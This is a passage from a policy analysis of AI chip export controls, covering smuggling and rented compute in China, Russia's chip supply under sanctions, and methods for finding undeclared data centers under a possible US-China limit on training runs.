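The simplest way around the controls is to buy chips in a country where they can be sold legally and ship them to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, collects evidence of smuggling from six news organizations. One smuggler handled an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

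Such cases include only the smuggling that authorities or journalists have found. To estimate the total, CNAS built a probabilistic model that extrapolates from the known cases. Its median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how many shipments go undetected.

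A later estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is much higher. It counts nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 from indictments and investigative reporting alone. Allowing for undetected shipments, it puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The lower end is better supported than the rest of the range because it is essentially the documented count.

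Trade statistics also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the smuggler's price of $50,000 each, the difference would pay for about 64,000 H100s. Part of the difference may have an innocent explanation, such as goods passing through a third port, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

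Smuggling gives China a substantial number of chips, but they are poorly suited to large training runs because they arrive in batches of different models, without the manufacturer's support, and an operator has to combine them into one cluster. A ban on re-export makes the chips more expensive and the trade riskier, even when it doesn't stop smuggling.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also rent chips over the internet instead of importing them. Until recently this was largely legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

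Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that could be available to them, and it would be several times larger than any estimate of the chips inside China. Even the lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled.

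The November 2026 rule requires a license for chips in any data center that gives companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one large cluster among several addresses. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad come under the rule if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies.

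The threshold is low enough to prevent frontier training but still allows serious work. At the training speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about three months to match the compute used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer could also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, though it could not easily combine the rented chips for a single training run.

Enforcement depends on foreign data centers finding out who ultimately owns their customers, including those who come through an intermediary. The legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted whether existing law was enough. The AI Overwatch Act has provisions on remote access that might settle the question.

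### Stockpiles

Export controls restrict new deliveries but don't affect chips China already has, so Chinese companies have bought heavily each time before the controls were tightened. They acquired H800s before October 2023 and H20s before April 2025, and Huawei stocked up on Korean high-bandwidth memory before the ban of December 2024. Anthropic warned the US government in April 2025 that delaying the Diffusion Rule would give China another chance to stockpile chips, by bringing them in through third countries.

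Huawei's stock also includes processors that TSMC made. Huawei obtained well over a million of them through intermediaries that concealed the real customer, and used them in its Ascend AI chips. This is one reason figures for Ascend shipments in 2024 and 2025 overstate what Chinese factories could make by themselves. BIS now presumes that an advanced chip is meant for a data center, and so needs a license, unless an approved designer ordered it or the manufacturer can show otherwise.

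A stockpile of chips loses value as newer chips improve, and some of the older ones eventually fail. But it can support several years of training, or longer if the state moves the chips from commercial services to one project.

### Chips made in China

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them. Press reports in February 2025 put the yield, the share of chips that work, at close to 40 percent for Huawei's newest Ascend models. The yield had doubled within a year and may have risen since, but neither company publishes it.

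Memory is now the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. The ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from almost three times to nine by then, because Huawei is limited to manufacturing processes in the 5 to 7 nanometer class. Multiplying the two ratios for 2028 gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's computing power. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, it would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking the processor's circuits in layers, but the first Ascend chip built this way will not appear before 2030.

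Training also requires fast connections between chips, which otherwise sit idle waiting for data from one another. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips through a network that Huawei designed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the network's bandwidth at less than half that of Nvidia's equivalent, and mainstream AI software supports it less well. The network is still much faster than the standard connection Huawei used before, which was more than ten times slower than Nvidia's.

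A Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives the clearest view of what Chinese chips can do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and chip supply data to estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It projects that this will rise to 141,000 by early 2028. The site's current capacity is 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

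### How much compute China has in total

Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had AI chips equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025. About 1.2 million of these H100-equivalents were bought legally or made domestically, and a median estimate of 660,000 were smuggled.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity to get 2.7 million. A companion article estimates the total from the work that Chinese AI services perform and gets 2.8 million. The second method involves a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems. ChinaTalk's total differs from Epoch AI's mostly because ChinaTalk includes rented chips.

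The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. A later count, in the article on rented capacity, puts sales since 2022 at 20 million, of which the main American cloud providers hold about 16 million. China therefore has around 13 percent of the world's AI compute, and American companies have six to eight times as much as China. The Federal Reserve shares quoted earlier give a similar ratio of about five.

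Licensed sales were the largest potential gap in the controls. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by almost half, and they outnumber the median estimate for all chips smuggled since the controls began. The 3.4 million that companies applied to sell would have nearly tripled the stock. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s in one year would exceed everything China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

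### Whether the controls keep the gap or help close it

Supporters say the controls preserve a decisive gap in compute, and the evidence on hardware supports them. Chinese companies applied for several million advanced chips in six months, so China would almost certainly own that many more if it could buy freely. Its own factories cannot fill the gap before the end of the decade.

The chip shortage has kept China from leading in AI, but it is less clear whether the gap in compute is decisive. Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones with roughly a sixth of the compute, partly by learning from American work and partly because one laboratory needs only a small part of a country's chips for a training run. The shortage probably hurts most in the experiments before a large run and in serving customers afterwards.

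Critics argue that the controls have sped up Chinese self-sufficiency. Huawei and other domestic suppliers no longer face their strongest competitor at home, and Chinese laboratories have a reason to adapt their software to local chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei manager's claim that domestic companies have largely overcome the American restrictions on compute. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* says the claim still needs technical scrutiny.

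These claims show that Chinese companies are moving to domestic chips, but the number of those chips matters more, and it remains small. As of 2025, CNAS could identify only two models developed exclusively in China that had been trained on Chinese chips. Beijing had also been heavily subsidizing its chip industry since 2014, eight years before the first American rule. The controls very likely strengthened that effort, mainly by giving Chinese chipmakers customers.

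The effect of export controls depends on which goods the West withholds. A ban on chips alone gives Huawei more orders, while a ban on tools and memory limits how many it can fill. If the United States withheld chips but let ASML and its Japanese competitors keep equipping Chinese factories, it would help build the industry that replaces Nvidia. That is roughly what happened with older lithography machines before 2024, and the critics' case is strongest for that kind of partial ban.

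Selling Nvidia chips to China would create a dependence that the United States could exploit later, for instance to punish a breach of an agreement. One argument against the export controls is that they gave up this leverage. But in 2025 China discouraged its companies from buying the H20 after Washington had allowed sales again, which suggests that it would limit any such dependence itself. Chips already delivered would also keep working after a cut-off. China has leverage of its own, as it showed when the United States traded the Affiliates Rule for rare earths. Because a government can trade export controls for minerals, they are useful in bargaining but an unreliable basis for a research restriction that has to last.

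### The precedent of CoCom

The West has run a similar technology embargo before. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on strategic exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and almost all of NATO. Members had to agree unanimously on common lists, but CoCom had no treaty or inspectors, and each member enforced the lists through its own law.

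The CoCom embargo helped keep the Soviet Union a follower in computing. At the end of the 1960s, Moscow decided to copy IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first Soviet-bloc versions came out in 1972, when IBM had already moved on to its next generation. Copying gave Soviet users access to Western software, but it also committed Soviet industry to a design that IBM controlled. Central planning and poor manufacturing quality also held Soviet computing back.

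CoCom's controls also leaked through every channel that now matters for chips. Soviet intelligence ran a large program to steal Western technology and buy it through front companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines for submarine propellers and disguised them in the export papers. Western governments learned of the sale only after the machines were in use. The Soviets also bought sensitive technology legally. In 1972 Washington licensed the sale of 164 American machines for grinding precision ball bearings, and critics later blamed that sale for more accurate Soviet missiles.

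Today's controls have one advantage over CoCom's, because only a few companies make the essential tools and memory, whereas dozens of Western firms could make a good milling machine. In other respects the task is harder. China is the world's largest electronics manufacturer and trades with every country a chip might pass through, while the Soviet Union traded little with the West. CoCom has also been replaced by the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and includes Russia, so the United States has to rely on its own rules for foreign products and on separate understandings with the Netherlands, Japan and others.

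### What denial can do for a research restriction

Denying chips works best against the largest projects. The table shows how long two clusters would need to reach various amounts of training compute, at the effective speed per chip assumed earlier. The first is about the largest cluster that the November 2026 rule lets a foreign data center rent to Chinese companies without a license. The second is Horinger, which uses only Huawei's chips.

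| Training compute | 760 rented H100s | Horinger (81,000 H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (ban in the MIRI draft) | 15 days | 3.4 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP (ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 5 months | 1.4 days |
| 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5) | 2.8 years | 9 days |
| 10^27 FLOP (ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre) | 42 years | 4.7 months |

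The figures for Horinger are optimistic because Ascend chips lose more time to slow connections. At a third of the assumed efficiency, the site could still train a model on the scale of GPT-5 in a month, but it would need 14 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. China could therefore cross the lower thresholds today with domestic chips alone, and export controls cannot prevent this. Colossus 2 could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in about ten days, but under export controls China would need a national project to complete one.

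The controls probably keep China from matching American hardware until at least the end of the decade. That would be long enough to cover a short pause, but not one that lasted for decades. The delay would also help less during a Western halt than it does in a race, because American AI would no longer be advancing while China caught up. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 10^26 in two years, and China could train it at Horinger in about two weeks.

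The controls do little to detect violations. License applications and customer checks show the US government where legally exported chips go, but not where smuggled or Chinese-made chips go. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act as a response to this problem. The controls also deter little, because a government that already lacks access to the best chips has less to lose. Easing the controls as a reward for accepting limits might influence Beijing more than tightening them as a punishment.

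Export controls cannot stop research that needs few chips. A team testing a new training method on a few hundred chips can buy them on the gray market, rent them below the licensing threshold or use Huawei's, and its results would help later, larger projects.

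## Russia under technology sanctions

Russia has had no legal source of advanced Western chips since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and seven other members of a sanctions coalition block a far wider range of exports to Russia than to China, including bearings and ordinary processors. Russia cannot replace the lost chips with domestic ones. Its best-known chip factory, Mikron in Zelenograd, makes chips at around 90 nanometers, a level that leading manufacturers reached in the early 2000s. Russia therefore shows how export restrictions can affect a state with almost no advanced chip industry.

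### What the embargo did to trade

The coalition keeps a common list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for weapons, with integrated circuits in the top tier. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), from the KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks this trade. It uses other countries' reported sales to Russia because Moscow stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022. By that measure, Russian imports of the listed goods fell by more than half in value and have not recovered, although the arms industry needs more of them than before the war. Direct sales from the coalition have almost disappeared, and China's share has risen from 25–30 percent to about 75 percent.

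Before the war, Russia bought most of its top-tier chips from the Netherlands. It seems to have stocked up, since monthly purchases there rose from about $20 million in 2021 to $63 million that December. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Hong Kong then became the largest supplier, but its deliveries barely made up for the Dutch ones alone. Many of the chips it sends are probably Western products that dealers resell at a markup.

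Smaller flows go through Turkey, Central Asia and the Gulf. As early as March 2023, *Russia avoids sanctions by buying EU-made chips & crucial semiconductors* (Nardelli, 2023) cited a European diplomat who said chips were reaching Russia through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. OSINT for Ukraine's *Where does Russia get its Microchips?* places most of the front companies in Hong Kong and Turkey. According to an earlier KSE study, the Emirates supplied about 5 percent of the listed goods in 2023. Both the Emirati and Turkish routes are hard to measure, because the Emirates publish no detailed trade data and Turkey imports so many of these goods for its own use.

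Pressure on middlemen can work quickly. India's monthly sales to Russia of one group of listed electronics were between $1 million and $10 million in 2023, but reached $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that it could punish them for financing such sales. In September, sales fell to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the American threat, though Moscow and New Delhi were also trying to balance their trade. But new controls tend to move smuggling elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how AI chip smuggling to China appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington tightened its rules for Central Asia and the Middle East.

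Researchers disagree about whether Russia's chip supply fell. The Moscow Times (2025) cites a US Commerce Department estimate that Russia lost nearly 70 percent of its access to semiconductors, but it also cites a Reuters review of customs records in which the declared value of chip imports rose sharply. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* also finds a sharp rise in Russian customs data. Imports of top-tier chips were worth $50 million to $150 million a month in early 2020 and 2021, about $200 million a month in mid-2023 and almost $300 million in December 2023.

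Exporting countries' figures miss a good deal, because a government under American pressure has a reason to hide its exports to Russia. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their data undercount evasion. Russian figures have become unreliable too. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%* reports that Russia officially imported about 37,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000 the year before. But a single Russian manufacturer, Rikor, told Kommersant that it had bought more than 120,000 in 2024, according to Notebookcheck. It is well established that direct trade collapsed, but it is unclear how much chip supplies fell, if at all, and Russia may well have spent more on chips in 2023 than before the war.

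### What Russia pays, and what it still gets

In 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much for listed goods as China's other customers did. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 percent above world prices for most of the war. The figures differ because they use different benchmarks and because Russia's other suppliers charge it a much smaller premium. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on how they group the goods and treat extreme prices. Russia already paid China more than other customers did before the invasion, possibly because it ordered better products or smaller quantities.

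Chips had one of the smallest markups among Chinese goods. The markup was large for computer-controlled machine tools, for which Russia has few alternatives to China, yet they are the only category Russia now imports more of than before the war. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) also found, in *Working Around Sanctions*, that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost imports for two thirds of strategic products. However, Russia's import prices jumped by 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022.

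Battlefield debris confirms that Western parts still reach Russia. After a Russian attack in October 2025, President Zelensky said that the roughly 550 drones and missiles had contained more than 100,000 foreign-made components. KSE had earlier traced about 95 percent of the foreign parts in captured weapons to companies based in coalition countries. Many are cheap chips that manufacturers sell by the million, so they are much harder to track than AI servers. For the same reason, finding them in a missile is weak evidence of whether Russia could assemble a large AI cluster.

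### Russia's AI compute and models

The state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex do most of Russia's work on large models. By the end of 2021, Yandex had three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total, and Sber had one with about 800. An A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so the four supercomputers together had the computing power of roughly 1,450 H100s.

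Neither company publishes a current count, but Sber's models give a clue to what it has now. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* lists a model that uses 36 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and learned from 14 trillion tokens. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

6 × (3.6 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

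That is about half of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 and 1/22 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. A thousand H100s could do it in 35 days at the speed assumed earlier. Sber's 800 prewar A100s would have needed about nine months at half their capacity, so Sber has probably added or rented chips since. AI-Radar mentions speed tests of a later, smaller GigaChat model on an H100, which Nvidia began shipping only after the invasion. Sber must have smuggled that chip, rented it or had someone else run the tests.

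Trade data give a rough idea of how much more Russia could have bought. If a tenth of the $200 million a month it spent on top-tier chips in mid-2023 had gone to H100s at the smuggler's price of $50,000 each, it would have received about 4,800 in a year. Complete servers enter under other customs headings and could add to this. A national total of 2,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents is consistent with this evidence. The upper figure is little more than an informed guess, but even that many would be only about 1 percent of China's stock.

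Sber's newest model is smaller than its predecessor and needs about a quarter as much memory per token for long texts, which helps a company short of hardware. On the tests in Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, it averages 60.1 points against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. But many of those tests are in Russian, and the card compares the finished model with V3.2, released in December 2025, rather than with the newer V4. On a test of practical command-line work, GigaChat scored 13.5 and DeepSeek 29.2.

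If GigaChat really matches DeepSeek V3.2, and V3.2 trails the American frontier by the Chinese average of seven months, then GigaChat is at about the level the American frontier reached in the spring of 2025. That would put Russia roughly a year and a half behind in late 2026, or more if Sber's choice of tests favors its model.

Russian developers also depend on Chinese work. Yandex started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the Russian bank T-Bank built its T-pro 2.0 on Qwen3. Even GigaChat 3.1, which AI-Radar describes as trained from scratch, uses a memory-saving method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Its model card, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, refers users to DeepSeek's instructions for running a model of that size.

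Because of the war, Russia has also lost many of the people who could build such models. In December 2022 its digital minister estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year and not come back. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept several foreign units and more than a thousand employees. The parent company, now called Nebius, rents AI computing power to Western customers, including Microsoft and Meta.

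### Military AI under a limit on training

A limit on large training runs would constrain Russia mainly through its chip suppliers. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in six months would take about 64,000 H100s, more than three times the upper guess for Russia's whole stock. At $50,000 each, they would cost $3.2 billion, which Sber alone could afford, as it earned about $17 billion in 2024. But someone would have to divert the chips from Western supply chains, or Huawei would have to sell Russia chips that Chinese companies want. Renting chips abroad has also become harder, because the American rule of November 2026 covers Russian customers as well as Chinese ones.

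Such a limit would barely affect the AI that Russia uses in Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, an attack drone that searches for and selects targets by itself. It runs on a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer module for robots. Nvidia rates even the fastest Orin module at about 7 percent of an H100's operations per second. Training the software also takes little computing power. A large object-recognition network of a common type needs on the order of 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can supply in a little over a day. Even the MIRI draft requires approval only at or above 10^22 FLOP.

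Electronic warfare needs even less for many tasks, such as recognizing the type of a radio signal. Influence operations use language models, which the operators can download. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian network of fake news sites was running versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on its own servers. A training limit would make more difference to military work that benefits from the most capable general models, such as finding new software flaws or analyzing large amounts of intelligence.

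Rules on use would have to cover the drones instead, and Russia opposes binding rules. It maintains that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. According to the United Nations, Russia voted against the first resolution on these weapons in November 2023, when a committee of the General Assembly approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. A year later, Russia was one of only three states to oppose the next one. In 2025, it also voted against a resolution on AI in the control of nuclear weapons, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

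Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States joined Russia in opposing the resolutions in 2025. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that 163 states supported negotiating rules on autonomous weapons in a vote on October 29, 2026. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among the nine that abstained.

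Three weeks later, a conference in Geneva tried to open negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority repeatedly weakened its text to win over both countries. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The final text asks states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding. According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, however, diplomats who spoke to The Guardian accused the Russians of stalling in bad faith but said the Americans had looked for a compromise, although the United States, like Britain, France and Germany, did not want a binding treaty. Any forum that gives Russia a veto would therefore be a poor place to negotiate limits on AI research.

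### Whether Russia could undermine a US-China agreement

The United States and China could make an agreement without Russia. On its own, Russia could break a strict limit but could not soon overtake the countries that kept it. Training GigaChat 3 Ultra already took three times the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft bans training, but its successor is still well behind models that anyone can download. The danger would grow with time, because at the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, a training run the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra's would match GPT-5 in just under three years if Russia had access to the best methods. Russia's absence would therefore matter much less in a pause of a year or two than in one that lasted for decades.

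Stealing a model would be a faster way for Russia to get around an agreement. It has capable intelligence services and more than enough chips to run a stolen model, since 16 H100s can hold one terabyte of parameters in memory. But it would still lack the compute to build a much better one.

Russia could do more damage by hosting another state's chips. If inspectors had access to data centers in China but not in Russia, a Chinese project could move across the border to a nuclear power that had not agreed to the restrictions. How much this would help China depends on the compute threshold. China could hide the few dozen H100s needed to cross 10^24 FLOP just as easily at home. The 64,000 needed for 10^27 would draw around 90 megawatts, so the site would be hard to hide in either country. Hosting would help most with projects that need a few thousand chips.

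Beijing would also have reasons to hesitate. Russian intelligence could gain access to its scarce chips and most sensitive research, and Moscow could seize them in a dispute. The parties could make hosting riskier still by accounting for every chip they produce or export, wherever it goes, because chips sent to Russia would then be missing from the Chinese register.

Russia needs no secret arrangement to get Chinese models, because its companies already download them for free. If China stopped training larger models, Russia would get no new ones to copy, but it could still improve the old ones. A thousand H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on such further training, in a little over a day. The limit would not bind Russia, so Russia could repeat this training as often as it liked.

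China supplies about three quarters of Russia's war-critical imports, so it could put pressure on Russia. It has not used this leverage to end the war, but it would have a stronger motive to restrain Russian AI if it had given up its own largest training runs. The two parties could also forbid their companies to publish or sell the weights of new models, though Russian developers would keep the weights they already have.

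## Finding undeclared data centers

An agreement between the United States and China would start with each state declaring its data centers, and neither would know what the other had left out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to be the first enforcement task to fail as the threshold for banned compute falls. Inspectors can monitor known chips at any threshold, but smaller hidden sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

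If the parties tracked every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, they would only have to look for chips that had gone missing before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking is feasible because so few companies make AI chips, their memory and the machines that print them. They think a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build today, and that even a simpler one would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied. The hidden stock would also shrink as chips wore out, because the owner could not easily replace them.

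### Sales records

Investigators could begin with the companies that made and sold the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a public count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

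The limit holds only if known owners keep their chips where they say they do. A sales record names the buyer but often not the building, and a government could order a company to move some of its chips to a secret site. Epoch AI's separate catalog of large data centers covers only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a wider search to collect public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that these were only 10 to 20 percent of the total, although most owners of the others had probably not tried to hide them. Public data on China is also sparse, and China is the country whose compliance would matter most to Washington.

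Governments can find undeclared data centers better than public researchers can, because they can demand customer lists from manufacturers and compare them with customs and bank records. How well this works depends more on the size of the order than on the size of the building. An order for 10,000 H100s would have cost around $300 million in 2025, and few companies could deliver it. A few hundred chips can pass through several resellers, and smugglers have good reason not to record their customers.

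### Cooling and electricity

States also watch one another with satellites, signals interception and other methods that need no help from the other side, which arms control negotiators call national technical means. In satellite images, analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what a facility would look like at three sizes:

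| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous power use | 10 megawatts | 1 megawatt | 0.1 megawatts |
| Typical cooling equipment | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | A few outdoor units on a 12-meter container |
| Where similar equipment is common | Very large buildings | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |
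| Data centers worldwide with at least this power use | 335 to 1,325 | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of the three facilities would fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is conspicuous. A facility a tenth of that size can use the same chillers as a hotel, and one a hundredth of the size has no distinguishing features on the outside. These comparisons rely on American building statistics, and rows of cooling towers beside small buildings may be more common in Chinese industrial zones.

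Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they too capture only the outside, and they need access to the airspace. The Open Skies Treaty let the United States and Russia make agreed observation flights over each other's territory, but both have since withdrawn, and China never joined.

Electricity records can also draw attention to a site, but they can't show that it contains AI chips. A data center draws almost the same power day and night, while the use of most commercial buildings rises and falls. But at 10 megawatts, the same pattern fits aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. It also fits American cryptocurrency mines, which numbered 137 in one government survey and averaged 75 megawatts each. At 1 megawatt, the pattern also fits cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets, and at 0.1 megawatts,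 it fits millions of customers in the United States alone.

Foreign investigators would also need the local utility's records, which a government hiding a data center could withhold or alter. A site that generates its own power leaves no utility record. Generating power on site would once have looked suspicious, but ordinary data centers increasingly do it too.

As the target gets smaller, false alarms become as much of a problem as missed sites. If analysts screened 30,000 data centers and wrongly flagged 1 percent, they would have 300 innocent buildings to rule out, and each might require an inspection that the host state resents. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm a suspicion, and vibration sensors can detect underground activity. But somebody has to place them near the site, so they are of little use for searching a country.

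### Construction, hiring and informants

A large data center takes many months to build, so construction can reveal it before any training starts. Epoch AI has used building permits, company documents and satellite images of construction to help confirm the details of known sites. A small facility needs fewer contractors and staff and leaves fewer such traces. If the owner installs the chips in an existing building, there may be almost no construction to see.

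Researchers are harder to replace than builders. MIRI's staff estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical workers and think that progress at the frontier may depend on a few hundred of them. If several dozen well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, foreign intelligence services would probably notice. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals and warned Stalin that the United States was working on a bomb. Such a pattern reveals that a project exists but not where its chips are, since researchers can work far from the machines they use.

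Informants can reveal undeclared data centers, but their value depends largely on how many people know the secret. If each insider has a 1 percent chance per year of telling a foreign government, a project with 200 insiders has an 87 percent chance of being exposed within a year, and one with 20 insiders has an 18 percent chance. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful in a state that can threaten all of them at once. Still, informants have revealed sites that inspectors had not found. An Iranian exile group, for example, publicly revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

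Signals interception is not especially promising, because the enormous amounts of data that chips in a training cluster exchange stay inside the building. Traffic to the outside network is occasional and looks ordinary, and a cluster with no outside connection sends nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten give no size limit for this method because its success depends more on the operator's precautions than on the number of chips.

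### How firm the 10-megawatt limit is

Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents for unconcealed facilities on a single test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognize data centers and tested it on known examples. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites Clymer's sample included, and a perfect score is much weaker evidence if there were only a few. With 10 sites, it would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 30 sites, the upper limit would be just under 10 percent. The four misses do not prove much either, because a program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16.

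The paper acknowledges that one study can show that detection is possible at this size, but not the size at which it stops being possible. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites using unpublished methods. The paper covers only specialized AI chips, not gaming processors that might be adapted. It does not examine whether governments would accept the necessary intrusion or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

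A state hiding a facility can disguise the building, keep its power supply out of the utility's records and limit who knows about it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state took such steps. They think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal, but they describe the whole question as poorly studied.

China has enough chips to fill many sites above the 10-megawatt detection limit, so a hidden facility there might be large enough to find. Russia has far fewer chips, divided among several owners, and they could all be at sites below the limit without anyone trying to hide them. Outsiders would then have to rely on sales records and informants. Missing these sites would matter little under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, but under the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24, most Russian violations could go unseen.

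### Combining several methods

Investigators would use all these methods together, and a site that escapes one may not escape another. If method *i* finds a given site with probability p_i, and the methods work independently, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

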